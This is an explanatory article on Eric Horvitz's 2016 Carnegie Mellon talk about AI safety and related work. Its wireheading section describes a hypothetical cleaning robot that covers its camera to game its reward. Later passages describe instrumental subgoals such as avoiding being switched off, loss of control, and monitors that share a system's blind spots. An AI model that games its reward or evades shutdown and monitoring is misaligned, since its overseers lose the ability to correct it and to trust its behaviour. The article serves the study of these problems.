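# Eric Horvitz's 2016 talk "Reflections on Safety and Artificial Intelligence"

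## The June 2016 workshop and how Horvitz came to speak there

The computer scientist Eric Horvitz gave the talk "Reflections on Safety and Artificial Intelligence" at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 27 June 2016, when he was director of Microsoft Research's laboratory in Redmond, Washington. He discussed how AI systems fail outside the laboratory and what research might prevent those failures. The next day, the university and the Obama White House held a joint public workshop on AI safety.

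The talk was an early discussion, by a senior researcher at a large technology company, of problems that AI safety researchers still work on, including situations that a system's designers did not foresee and reward signals that a system can learn to short-circuit. According to one attendee, Horvitz also brought up superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at most kinds of thinking, at a meeting that otherwise dealt mostly with near-term systems such as self-driving cars. Horvitz is now Microsoft's Chief Scientific Officer and has been with the company for more than 30 years, according to The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026).

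### Models, objectives and learning from reward

Horvitz holds a doctorate and a medical degree from Stanford. His doctoral work concerned machines that must act without full information and without enough time to work out the best answer from the information they have. For acting on incomplete information, decision theory has a standard rule. For each available action *a*, consider every outcome *o* that might follow, multiply its probability by its value, and add up the results:

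EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The best action is the one with the highest total, called its "expected utility". Horvitz also took into account the time the calculation itself takes. A program advising a doctor in an emergency should keep computing only while the expected improvement in its advice outweighs the harm of the delay. He also worked on algorithms that produce a usable answer early and refine it if they can run for longer.

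The probabilities in the formula come from the system's model, its internal description of the world, which it uses to predict what will happen and choose what to do. A navigation app's model is a map with typical speeds for each road. The app uses it to predict the arrival time for each route and recommends the fastest. If a bridge closed this morning and the app has no way to represent closures, it will send drivers to the bridge, and nothing in its calculations will look wrong. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) distinguishes uncertainties a computer can reason about explicitly, such as traffic on a road it knows, from things its models leave out entirely.

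The values come from the objective, which is whatever designers build or train the system to maximise. When someone sorts flights by price, for example, the website's only objective is a low price, so the top result may leave at four in the morning and involve two changes.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. A dog learns to sit in much the same way, by trying various things and repeating those that earn a biscuit. For a machine, the reward is a number that serves as the objective. The designer chooses the reward and leaves the machine to find a method, so training pushes just as hard towards a badly chosen reward as towards a good one. Five months after the talk, Horvitz (2016) mentioned the technique in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, when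 discussing robots that learn to act in the physical world through repeated trials.

### The Asilomar panel and the hundred-year study

Horvitz had been organising discussions of AI's risks for about eight years before the Pittsburgh meeting. In 2008, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), he commissioned a panel on the long-term future of the field, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. One subgroup considered the pace of progress and the fear of losing control, another considered shorter-term problems such as privacy and criminal uses of AI, and another considered law and ethics. The members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

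Horvitz and Selman's (2009) interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, described the panel's overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on control suggested outreach to explain how unlikely such outcomes were. But its members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could do technical work on how likely one was.

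Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency, and that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. Horvitz's summary of the panel also softened. The 2009 report refers to "overall skepticism", while his 2016 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, refer to "differences" over the rise of superintelligence and a need to study the specification, robustness and control of behaviour. The two descriptions are compatible, since a mostly sceptical panel can contain dissenters, but the slides alone don't show which way the majority leaned.

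In 2014 Horvitz proposed to Stanford a programme that would repeat such an exercise every five years for a century, and he and his wife funded it. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), the memo that framed the programme, lists eighteen topics, two of which bear directly on the Pittsburgh talk. Under "Safety and autonomy", Horvitz asks how to ensure that a system behaves appropriately when it meets new situations in the "open world", the real setting of its use, which contains things its designers neither described nor tested. He also asks whether a system could recognise that it does not know enough to act, and turn to people for help. Under "Loss of control of AI systems", he asks whether the feared outcomes are possible, how they might come about, and what research would make them less likely. He argues that anxieties deserve an answer even if they prove unwarranted,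 since a study might show that the feared outcome cannot happen.

In the same memo, Horvitz wrote that hospitals and transport systems were slow to adopt AI methods that already worked, and that people were dying as a result. He expected these missed opportunities to continue to outweigh the concerns that some had voiced about AI. His case for safety research therefore did not depend on AI being dangerous on balance.

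### "Rise of Concerns about AI"

Before the talk, Horvitz had set out his views most fully in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015), a short article he wrote with Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of AAAI. The article responded to a year of headlines in which prominent people, mostly from outside computer science, had described AI as a threat to human survival. Dietterich and Horvitz urged their colleagues to concentrate on five nearer classes of risk.

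They begin with bugs. AI software has programming errors like any other software, but it is also hard to guarantee that a system built by machine learning behaves properly, and to get good behaviour from any AI system when its inputs are surprising or confusing. For the last problem, they suggest a separate monitoring process that continually watches what the system does, checks it against the designer's intentions, and steps in or raises an alarm when the two diverge. They then turn to cyberattacks. An attacker who can alter the training data, or the trade-offs written into a system's objective, can change its behaviour without touching the rest of the program.

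Dietterich and Horvitz name another class of risk after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the tale of a servant whose enchanted broom obeys him too literally. In their example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 miles an hour. At that speed a 25-mile trip takes 12 minutes, compared with 30 at 50 miles an hour. If the objective counts only minutes, the dangerous trip is better, because the risk to pedestrians is left out. Dietterich and Horvitz conclude that a system must reason about what people intend, judge whether most people would find the requested behaviour reasonable, and recognize when to stop and ask. They add that many of the stories about out-of-control superintelligence are variations on this theme. That remark matters for the later talk because it implies that the remote fear of superintelligence and everyday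 engineering faults are instances of one problem.

The fourth class is shared autonomy, in which a machine and a person pass control back and forth. Misunderstandings when pilots took over from autopilots have led to airline accidents, because a person who has not been paying close attention does not know the state of the aircraft. The last class is the economic effect of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

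In the article, Dietterich and Horvitz are sceptical about superintelligence but do not dismiss it. They hold that an intelligence explosion runs counter to what computer scientists understand about computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires, and the limits it places on learning and reasoning. This is a rather weak argument for safety, because such limits apply to every reasoner, people included, and so might slow a self-improving system down without keeping it anywhere near human ability. Dietterich and Horvitz partly concede this, noting that nobody had explored the possibility of an intelligence explosion in depth with formal methods and allowing that self-design could still produce significant jumps in competence. They also point out that a system in charge of weapons, financial markets or equipment for synthesising biological molecules would not need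 much intelligence to be dangerous.

They argue that computer scientists should investigate any possible route to loss of control, even if they think the risk is very small and far off, and should adopt safety practices if the risk proves significant. Horvitz had said something similar in public that spring. Journalists had sometimes portrayed him as disagreeing with Bill Gates, who had expressed concern about superintelligence. In *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*, Galef (2015) reported that Horvitz told a radio audience that accounts of such disagreements were overblown.

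### The White House series and the Pittsburgh meeting

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, announced a set of public workshops on AI and a new interagency group to follow the technology. Ed Felten, its deputy chief technology officer, wrote the announcement, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the risks he raised concerned jobs and regulation, but he noted that AI systems "can also behave in surprising ways" and that people increasingly rely on them to advise decisions and operate machinery.

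Bender (2016), in *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group*, lists the four workshops originally planned: law and governance in Seattle on 24 May, AI for social good in Washington on 7 June, safety and control in Pittsburgh on 28 June, and near-term social and economic effects in New York on 7 July. A public report was to follow later in the year. By September, Felten and Lyons (2016) counted five events and 161 responses to a request for written comments.

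According to the attendee, the Pittsburgh meeting was largely Felten's idea. William Scherlis, who directed Carnegie Mellon's Institute for Software Research, organised it at the university. In *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, Spice (2016) quotes Scherlis as saying that engineering practice for AI was still forming, so there was a "window of opportunity" to build safety into it, ideally without giving up much functionality or capacity to learn.

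The organisers asked in their announcement, Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), how the people who develop AI, the people who apply it, and the "assurance community" (engineers whose job is to show that a system is safe) could work together. They wrote that many technical leaders saw confidence in safety as the main limit on the use of AI. Their example was a self-driving car passing through a highway construction zone on a rainy night. It is a good example because rain degrades what the sensors pick up, and cones and temporary signs contradict the permanent road markings. In Spice's version, the car also needs to get a human driver's attention and hand over control, which is the shared-autonomy problem from the 2015 article in conditions that make a handover especially risky. The organisers added that assurance is harder still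 when systems keep learning, and so change their behaviour after testing, or when they interact with other learning systems from different developers.

Horvitz was a natural person to ask. Earlier in June he had spoken at the Washington workshop on AI for social good. Dietterich, Tom Mitchell and Manuela Veloso were also on the program in Pittsburgh. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists all three as members of the AAAI panel.

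### The date of the talk and the surviving record

The two days in Pittsburgh were strictly two events, though Horvitz later cited the occasion as a White House OSTP-CMU meeting and the attendee's notes treat it as a single conference. Carnegie Mellon University's programme, *Recorded Sessions* (2016), lists an "Exploratory Technical Workshop on Safety and Control for AI" on Monday 27 June, which the university co-sponsored with its own Science of Security Lablet. The public workshop, with OSTP as co-sponsor, followed on Tuesday 28 June and had seventeen speakers besides the two hosts. Monday's workshop had nine speakers, and the organisers meant it as preparation for Tuesday, when they planned to present its results.

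Horvitz appears only on the Monday, in an opening session called "Context", after Scherlis and Felten. Microsoft's entry for *Reflections on Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the same date and technical workshop. The talk still had a White House connection, since Felten shared the session and the day was meant to support the public event. But it was a "keynote" only loosely, because the announcement promised keynote talks for the public workshop, where Horvitz was not on the programme. The slide file is named "ostp-cmu_ai_safety_framing_talk", and a framing talk, which lays out questions for others to take up, would suit a session called "Context". Horvitz calls it just a presentation in his own list of talks in *AI, Responsibility, and Society*.

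The slides and a video of the talk survive, and Horvitz linked to both in his Senate testimony of 30 November 2016. Microsoft's entry for the talk, which has no abstract, went online the day before that hearing. Statements below about the talk's content are based on the attendee's notes and the testimony, not on the slides or the video.

Each source has weaknesses. The attendee's notes give Horvitz two paragraphs, one of them on the questions afterwards. The attendee selected points related to their interest in whether people can keep control of advanced AI, and warned that this made such topics look more prominent than they had been. The notes also leave some terms unexplained. A reader asked about three terms from the meeting, including "reflective analysis", which Horvitz had reportedly suggested as a safeguard, but the attendee explained only one of the other two.

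The testimony is in Horvitz's own words, but he prepared it for senators five months after the talk, and it covers jobs, privacy and medicine as well as safety. It mentions the talk once, as an overview of safety and control, in a footnote to a sentence about failsafe design, the engineering practice of making a whole system move to a safe state when one of its parts fails. The footnote documents a link between the talk and failsafe design. Any link between the talk and the testimony's other safety methods is an inference from the close dates and shared subject.

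## The failures Horvitz described and the research he proposed

### Combining models

According to the attendee, Horvitz argued that designers should look for "unknown unknowns" as well as reducing the errors that show up in a single model. These are aspects of the world that a system's model leaves out, so the system cannot assign them a probability. He proposed "stacking" several models and looking at problems that appear in any of them.

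Horvitz had discussed this theme in his 2008 presidential address to AAAI, "Artificial Intelligence in the Open World". Dietterich (2024) begins a survey of the subject in *AI in Open Worlds* with that address.

Suppose a self-driving car uses three models to detect hazards, and each misses 2% of them. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same hazard with probability 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 times in a million. If they always miss the same hazards, the probability is 2%, which is 2,500 times as high. Even if only half of each model's misses come from a shared blind spot and the rest are independent, all three fail together about 1% of the time. So the benefit of adding models depends almost entirely on how different they are.

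Acting whenever any one model gives a warning also increases the number of false alarms. If each of the three models raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless scenes, and the alarms are independent, at least one model will raise one on almost 3% of those scenes. Engineers reviewing a design can investigate every one, but a car that braked for all of them would be hard to use and possibly dangerous to the driver behind.

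### Searching for confident mistakes

Four months after the talk, Horvitz and three co-authors published *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), which presents a different way to look for unknown unknowns in classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. Their example is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may learn to rely on colour alone and then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Three classifiers trained on those pictures might all make that mistake, and comparing them would then not reveal it.

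Lakkaraju and colleagues define an unknown unknown as an item that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. A "known unknown" is an error it makes with low confidence, which a designer can catch by sending doubtful cases to a person. This definition of unknown unknowns lets researchers count them, but it is narrower than the one in the talk, because a confident mistake is only one symptom of something missing from a model.

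Their method needs no access to the classifier's workings or its training data. It starts with all the items the classifier has confidently put in one category, chosen because wrong entries there are harmful. An "oracle", a person who can supply the true answer, checks a limited number of them. Each check earns 1 point if it exposes a mistake and 0 if it doesn't, minus an amount for the person's time.

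To decide what to check, the method first groups items with similar features that the classifier labelled with similar confidence. It then treats the groups as slot machines with unknown payouts. It checks one item in each group, then repeatedly picks the group with the best combination of average score so far and a bonus for groups it has seldom tried. Because each check uses up part of a group, the method gives less weight to old results as the group shrinks.

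Lakkaraju and colleagues tried this on four collections. For the 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, they trained the classifier only on black dogs and non-black cats. For two sets of 10,000 sentences, mostly about films, they removed some kinds of sentence from the training data. For 50,000 Amazon reviews, they trained the classifier on electronics reviews and tested it on book reviews. The oracle could check a fifth of the confidently labelled items.

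On all four collections, the full method did better than checking items at random, checking those the classifier was least sure of, or checking those least like the training data. The last comparison is the most impressive because that approach used the training data, which the new method did not use. In the photograph collection, the method often sampled the groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs but sampled the white cats much less, because the classifier's training data included white cats and it made few mistakes on them.

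Lakkaraju and colleagues state that the method assumes mistakes cluster and the recorded features can distinguish the clusters. Otherwise, no method would do better than blind search. In three of the four collections, the researchers had created the gap in the training data, which made clustering likely. The method also searches only the items in the collection, so if there are no photographs of foxes, it cannot reveal that the classifier labels foxes as cats.

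Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, found a further weakness. Because every mistake earns the same score, the search gains nothing by leaving a group where mistakes are plentiful. In their reconstruction of the photograph experiment, most of the first five mistakes found by the best possible strategy of this kind were photographs of similar tabby cats near a cage, which would teach a designer less than five different failures would.

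Bansal and Weld therefore scored a set of mistakes by how much of the test data resembled at least one of them. By that measure, their search did 24% to 46% better than the earlier one. As they acknowledge, the comparison favours their search because the earlier one was designed for a different goal. But their goal seems closer to Horvitz's, because someone looking for what a model leaves out wants to know how many gaps there are and how far each extends. A long list of examples from one gap would not show either.

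### Decisions that depend on uncertain numbers

The attendee also reports that Horvitz discussed optimisation under uncertain parameters and sensitivity analysis, but gives no examples. A parameter is a number in a model, such as the probability that a shape beside the road is a pedestrian. Here the model includes the relevant fact, but nobody knows the parameter's exact value.

Suppose stopping a car does 1 unit of harm, in delay and discomfort, and hitting a pedestrian does 1,000. If the probability of a pedestrian in the car's path is *p*, the expected harm of driving on is 1,000 × *p*. The car should stop when this exceeds 1, which happens when *p* is above 0.001. If the car's best estimate of *p* is 0.0005, the expected harm of driving on is 0.5, so the car should continue.

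Sensitivity analysis means changing the probability to see whether the decision changes. If the evidence fits any probability from 0.0001 to 0.005, the expected loss from driving on is between 0.1 and 5. That range crosses the threshold, so the probability is too uncertain to support the decision to continue. If the range were 0.0001 to 0.0008, the same best estimate would be safe to act on.

The losses assigned to the outcomes should be tested in the same way. If hitting a pedestrian is assigned a loss of 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.0001, and the car should stop across nearly all of the wider range.

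Optimisation under uncertainty then picks an action while allowing for error in the best estimate. One method averages over the possibilities. If there is an 80% chance that the right figure is 0.0005 and a 20% chance that it is 0.005, the average is 0.0014, and the car should stop, even though it would drive on if it used only the likelier figure. A more cautious method prepares for the worst plausible case, in which the loss is 5 from driving on and 1 from stopping. That also favours stopping, but a car that always assumed the worst would stop for almost every shadow. Often the best choice is to slow down so that the sensors can collect more evidence and narrow the range before the car has to choose.

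None of this helps with a hazard the model has no parameter for, such as the closed bridge that the navigation app could not represent. That is presumably why Horvitz separated robustness to errors within a model from robustness to what the model omits. The attendee noticed the same distinction in Dietterich's presentation the next day.

### Wireheading and "reflective analysis"

Horvitz also raised "wireheading", in which a reinforcement learning system interferes with its own reward signal instead of doing its task. According to the attendee, he believed "reflective analysis" could guard against it. The attendee did not define the term, but one plausible reading is that a system examines its own plans before acting.

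A hypothetical cleaning robot earns a point for every minute its camera sees no dirt. In an hour, it would earn 50 points by cleaning, because dirt would be visible for the first ten minutes, and 60 by putting tape over the lens. A robot that chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward will cover the lens.

Now suppose the robot also has a description of what the reward is meant to measure, a clean floor, and judges each plan by that current objective. It predicts what the floor will look like under each plan and ignores what the camera will report. Cleaning gives 50 minutes of clean floor and the tape gives none, so the robot rejects the tape. By the same reasoning, it would reject a plan to rewrite its objective, because a robot that no longer aimed for clean floors would leave them dirty.

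The check fails if the objective it applies is wrong. If the designer wrote the objective as "no dirt in view of the camera", covering the camera with tape gets a perfect score. The check also fails if the robot's model of itself is wrong. The robot might push a sofa against a wall without predicting that the sofa will block its camera. That plan passes the check, the reward goes up, and training makes the robot more likely to move sofas. Many reinforcement learning systems can't run such a check at all. They learn which actions have earned reward in the past without predicting consequences, so they have no plan to examine.

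The 2015 article may explain what Horvitz meant. Dietterich and Horvitz recommended a separate monitoring process, which they described as "layers of reflection", and suggested that it could also reveal a cyberattack by detecting abnormal behaviour inside a system. If "reflective analysis" meant this kind of monitoring, another program would watch the robot and raise an alarm when it reached for the tape. This could work for a robot that makes no plans, but the monitor would need its own view of the room. If it relied on the robot's camera, the tape would block its view too, just as combining models fails when they share a blind spot.

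The questions after the talk turned to objectives with the wrong structure. Someone the attendee does not name argued that people often dislike the results of the trade-offs they claim to value, so designers should be uncertain about the form of a utility function as well as the numbers in it.

Suppose a hospital's managers ask a scheduling program to minimise patients' total waiting time. Under one schedule, ten patients wait 30 minutes each, for a total of 300 minutes. Under another, nine patients wait 5 minutes each and the tenth waits four hours, for a total of 285 minutes. The program picks the second schedule, and most managers would be appalled. Giving waiting time more weight does not help, because both totals rise in proportion. The objective lacks a term for the longest wait, and a sensitivity analysis that varied only the existing numbers would not reveal the omission. A robot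 that checked its plans against this objective would approve the bad schedule too.

### Safety methods in the Senate testimony

Horvitz's testimony to senators covered a wider set of concerns and methods, some of which he may also have discussed in Pittsburgh. He said that AI would become more common in safety-critical uses such as surgery, air transport and weapons, and that researchers needed to study the many ways in which systems that learn and reason could take costly, unintended actions. He mentioned attacks on one or more components of a system and, without giving an example, problems with "actions that are not considered by the system". He also noted fears that smart systems might modify themselves, shifting "their own operating parameters and machinery". He attributed those fears to others and did not assess them, but counted them among the concerns that should guide research.

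His first remedy was verification, which means proving that a system's behaviour stays within stated limits. Engineers can do this by analysing the system beforehand or monitoring it as it runs. For a lift, they might prove that no sequence of button presses opens the doors between floors. Verification quickly becomes harder as systems grow more complex. A controller with 30 on-off settings has more than a billion possible states, and verifying a self-driving car involves the state of the street as well as the car's own. Monitoring doesn't require engineers to consider every state in advance, but it may detect a problem too late for the system to recover.

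Horvitz also suggested building on control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine on course. Engineers could add models of sensor error, use machine learning to learn about the surroundings, and then guarantee that the probability of failure stays within a chosen limit. He cited Sadigh and Kapoor (2016), *Safe Control under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*. Kapoor was Horvitz's colleague at Microsoft Research in Redmond.

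Their method replaces a fixed rule, such as "stay below the ceiling", with a requirement about probability:

P(the rule holds at time *t*) > 1 − ε

Here ε is the chance of failure that the designer will tolerate. In an earlier version of the work, *Safe Control under Uncertainty* (Sadigh and Kapoor, 2015), a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, has to take off, travel a short distance and land without hitting a ceiling whose exact position is uncertain. The researchers set ε at 0.05, so at each moment the probability that the aircraft is in a safe position must be above 95%. The aircraft's initial estimate of the ceiling's height was too high and would have led to a crash, but it revised the estimate from sensor readings at every step.

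When the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the 95% requirement becomes a safety margin of about 1.64 standard deviations, the usual measure of a curve's spread. If the estimated height of a ceiling is 3 metres with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the aircraft must stay below about 2.67 metres. Once better readings cut the standard deviation to 5 centimetres, it can rise to about 2.92 metres. The margin shrinks as the estimate becomes more certain, without a designer having to set it by hand.

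The guarantee is weaker than it may sound because it applies to each moment separately. With 14 independent moments at 95%, the chance of getting through all of them safely would be only about even. Errors at neighbouring moments are usually related, so the real risk would probably be lower, but a limit for a whole flight needs a much smaller ε. The calculation also depends on the bell curve. Sadigh and Kapoor argue that this is not very restrictive, because it covers a broad family of learned classifiers and can approximate many other cases. That is reasonable for errors in measuring a ceiling, but it does not cover a cable hanging from the ceiling that the classifier cannot detect. Horvitz told senators that such guarantees hold only if the assumptions about the world are correct.

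For failures that get past these methods, Horvitz recommended failsafe design. Railway brakes are a standard engineering example, in which air pressure holds the brakes off, so a leak applies them and stops the train. AI systems often lack such an obvious safe state. A self-driving car that stops in the fast lane may cause the accident that stopping was meant to prevent, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Horvitz added that companies might need shared practices for testing new systems, organising trials and reporting the results.

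One possible safe state is to give control to a person, and Horvitz treated this handover as a research problem of its own. He wanted systems to take account of people's attention and intentions, to explain their own conclusions and actions, and to make sure that people understand the state of the task, especially during a handover. The time for a handover is often short. At 30 metres per second, about 67 miles per hour, a car travels 150 metres in the five seconds a distracted driver takes to grasp the situation, so the car has to recognise trouble at least that far ahead. Unknown unknowns are the hardest case, because a system that is confident and wrong will not detect that it needs to hand over control.

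### The "elephant in the room"

Horvitz ended the talk with superintelligence. The attendee writes that the subject drew amused reactions from the audience, and that Horvitz called it the "elephant in the room" and the reason some people had come. He told the scientists present that they would have to engage with the public's concerns, and added that some experts were worried too and also needed a response. By the attendee's account, most people in the room thought such worries were misplaced. The reference to experts mattered there because it meant that better public relations would not be enough.

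According to the attendee, Horvitz did not say whether he found the concerns reasonable. The attendee was looking for such a remark and would probably have recorded one. Horvitz may still have had an opinion, since he and Dietterich had already set out their doubts and their case for further research in the 2015 article.

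## Other safety proposals of 2016 and the government's response

Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, spoke later at the same meeting and was more definite about superintelligence than Horvitz. According to the attendee, he described worries about it as "extreme versions of accident risk" and thought it was too early to work on them directly. He said anyone who wanted to address them should start with the safety of current systems. Most of his talk summarised a paper that he and five co-authors had published that month.

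### Five problems for systems that learn

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues describe five ways a machine learning system can cause harm its designers did not intend. They illustrate each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

The robot might cause "negative side effects" by knocking over a vase because that lets it clean faster. Its objective measures only dirt, so there is no penalty for breaking the vase. The designer could add one, but the robot might then short out a socket or damage a wall. A more general solution is to penalise any change to the room. However, if change is measured from the room's starting state, the robot will also resist changes that people make, and might put back every chair that someone moves. A better baseline is how the room would have looked if the robot had stood still. The robot is then penalised for breaking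 the vase, but not for a chair that someone else moves. Even standing still can be a poor baseline, since a robot that stops abruptly while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

In one example of "reward hacking", a robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its vision or covers the mess with something it cannot see through.

"Scalable oversight" is the problem of training a system when good feedback is hard to get. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but set aside a phone that someone has dropped. The staff could tell it what to do with each item, but they have other work. If the robot picks up 500 items a day and can ask about five, it has to infer what to do with the other 99% from those five answers.

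"Safe exploration" matters because a system that learns by trial and error might try something too dangerous to do even once. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. The last problem is "distributional shift", a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained and those in which it is used. Habits that the robot learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor, and the robot might give no sign that anything was wrong.

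Two of these problems, reward hacking and distributional shift, overlap clearly with Horvitz's talk. Amodei and colleagues call reward hacking a generalisation of wireheading, and a system faces distributional shift when it enters the open world. They also suggest making a robot uncertain about its objective and having it presume that unplanned changes are usually for the worse. After Horvitz's talk, someone made a similar point about uncertainty over the form of a utility function.

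But Horvitz started from a system that chooses actions by calculating with a model, and asked what the model might leave out, whereas Amodei and colleagues asked what a system might learn when its behaviour comes from rewards or examples. The problem of safe exploration arises only when a system learns by acting, and the attendee's notes on Horvitz's talk contain nothing like it. Sensitivity analysis requires a number with a known meaning, such as the probability that a shape is a pedestrian. A large neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, and an engineer who changes one usually can't tell which assumption about the world has changed.

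The attendee thought the paper restated much of the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, in language that mainstream researchers found easier to accept. Amodei and colleagues classify accidents by where the technical design process went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), a later criticism, matches three of the five problems with real cases and looks for aspects that such classifications miss. For example, handing control of a car to an inattentive driver is hard to fit under any of the five problems.

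### Dietterich on known and unknown unknowns

Dietterich, who also spoke at the meeting, held views closer to Horvitz's. He had covered the same topics in his presidential address to AAAI early in 2016. The published version includes later material, and in it Dietterich thanks more than thirty people, including Horvitz, for suggestions.

He argues that no system can have a complete model. Nobody can list everything that must be true for a car to start, down to the absence of a potato in the tailpipe, or every consequence of starting it. A complete model would also be impractical to learn, because in machine learning, roughly:

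error rate ∝ model complexity / amount of training data

A model twice as complex needs about twice as much data to be equally accurate. Every system has to act on a model that is incomplete and partly wrong, and Dietterich offers four ideas for handling the errors and four for handling the gaps.

The first four are for known unknowns, the uncertainties that a model represents. Robust optimisation chooses a plan as if an opponent could alter the uncertain numbers, but limits the total alteration because every plan would look terrible without a limit. Regularisation penalises complicated rules during learning, so that a system doesn't just memorise its examples. Risk-sensitive objectives give extra weight to bad outcomes. Robust inference carries uncertainty about the probabilities through the calculation, for instance by using a set of probability distributions.

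Dietterich's example of a risk-sensitive objective maximises the average of the worst 10% of outcomes instead of the overall average. In his illustration, this raises the average of the worst 10% from 3.06 to 3.94 but gives up some of the best outcomes. He cites a proof that such a plan is also the best against an opponent who can make any sequence of events up to ten times as likely as the model predicts. If the model gives a disaster a probability of 1%, the plan allows for 10%. The plan makes no allowance for a disaster missing from the model, because ten times a probability of zero is zero.

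The other four ideas address those missing aspects, the unknown unknowns. A system can try to detect when its model no longer fits. It can use a causal model, which tends to work better in new conditions than one based on correlations. It can also combine several methods. Finally, its designers can expand the model, although every addition may introduce new errors.

His results show how difficult detection is. His group at Oregon State University trained a program to sort photographs of stream insects into 54 categories. Real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and the program assigned each of these to one of the 54 categories. When the researchers let it decline to answer if its confidence was low, it still accepted more than 20% of the unfamiliar objects and rejected the same share of the familiar insects. A separate anomaly detector did better in a test on letters of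 the alphabet, but to miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half of the familiar ones, and a car that asked for help that often would be of little use.

Combining methods is the idea closest to Horvitz's stacking of models. Dietterich's best evidence for it is SATzilla, a program that chooses among several solvers for logic problems. It solved 92% of 1,490 problems within the time limit, compared with 80% for the best single solver shown. This supports stacking less than it appears to, because a logic solver can check whether a proposed solution works, so only one solver needs to succeed, whereas three hazard detectors that disagree about a shadow have no way to check which is right.

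### Loss of control and the fear of a backlash

Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research, went further than Horvitz, Amodei or Dietterich. He warned about instrumental subgoals, intermediate aims that help a system achieve almost any final aim. For example, a program that has to deliver as many parcels as possible will deliver more if it has more vans and nobody switches it off, so it may pursue both, although no one gave it either aim.

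According to the attendee, Mallah also argued that discovery in an open world leads to self-discovery, which can lead to reward hacking or loss of control. The notes don't include his reasoning, but presumably a system that explores its surroundings will eventually learn about the parts that affect it, including its reward sensor and its off switch. If so, two of Horvitz's concerns are in tension, because a richer model of the world would help a system both to cope with surprises and to wirehead.

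Mallah added that even a slight mismatch between a system's values and people's could lead to a very bad outcome, because the parameters of a machine learning system don't correspond neatly to what people care about. The harm depends on what the system can do. A slightly wrong objective in a meeting scheduler wastes an afternoon, but the same error in a system that could acquire money and computers might be irreversible. Amodei had also discussed flawed objectives and reward hacking, so he and Mallah seem to have disagreed more about when to study extreme cases than about how these failures happen.

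The audience listened politely to Mallah, but nobody asked him about his talk in the panel that followed. Claire Le Goues of Carnegie Mellon urged people to deal with existing problems before talking about Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Someone later asked John Launchbury of DARPA, the US defence research agency, whether countries racing to develop AI should go "slow and secure" or "fast and risky". People laughed, and Launchbury answered "fast and secure".

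Several speakers worried more about the public's reaction to an accident. Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, said that AI could soon save hundreds of lives, but that an accident might lead to a freeze on research because people would overlook those lives. He was thinking of the next 12 to 24 months. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared this to genetically modified crops in Europe, where public opposition had prevented widespread cultivation.

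This fear gave researchers a strong reason to prevent newsworthy accidents, but much less reason to study a danger that had not yet caused any. It also gave them some reason to discourage talk of that danger. The attendee thought the strategy made sense only if long-term worries were completely unfounded.

The attendee's notes are selective, and their commitment to long-term AI safety meant they were not a neutral observer. Between 70 and 100 people were watching at any given time, and the attendee spoke to about a dozen who were not from organisations concerned with existential risk. They wrote that nobody seemed familiar with research on controlling advanced AI, but later conceded that they had not asked.

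The attendee's account of the general mood does have some independent support, though. AAAI stated in its written comments to the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, according to the excerpts in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. The same collection includes comments from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which took the prospect seriously. The institute proposed four research topics for long-term concerns, two of which, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were also among Amodei's five problems. This overlap supports Amodei's view that work on current systems could help with later ones. The institute's list also included stopping a system from resisting human interruption, which Amodei and colleagues mention only in passing.

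### The October 2016 report and research plan

The government published its report on 12 October 2016 under the same title as Felten's announcement in May, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Felten co-chaired the subcommittee that wrote the report, which was part of the National Science and Technology Council, the body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies.

The subcommittee wrote that developers should not deploy a system without justified confidence that it is safe and controllable. It described the move from the "closed world" of the laboratory to the "open world" as a major challenge, and quoted Amodei and colleagues' list of five problems in full. It also reported Moore's view that, because AI systems are opaque, the most effective precaution is to list many bad outcomes and test for each.

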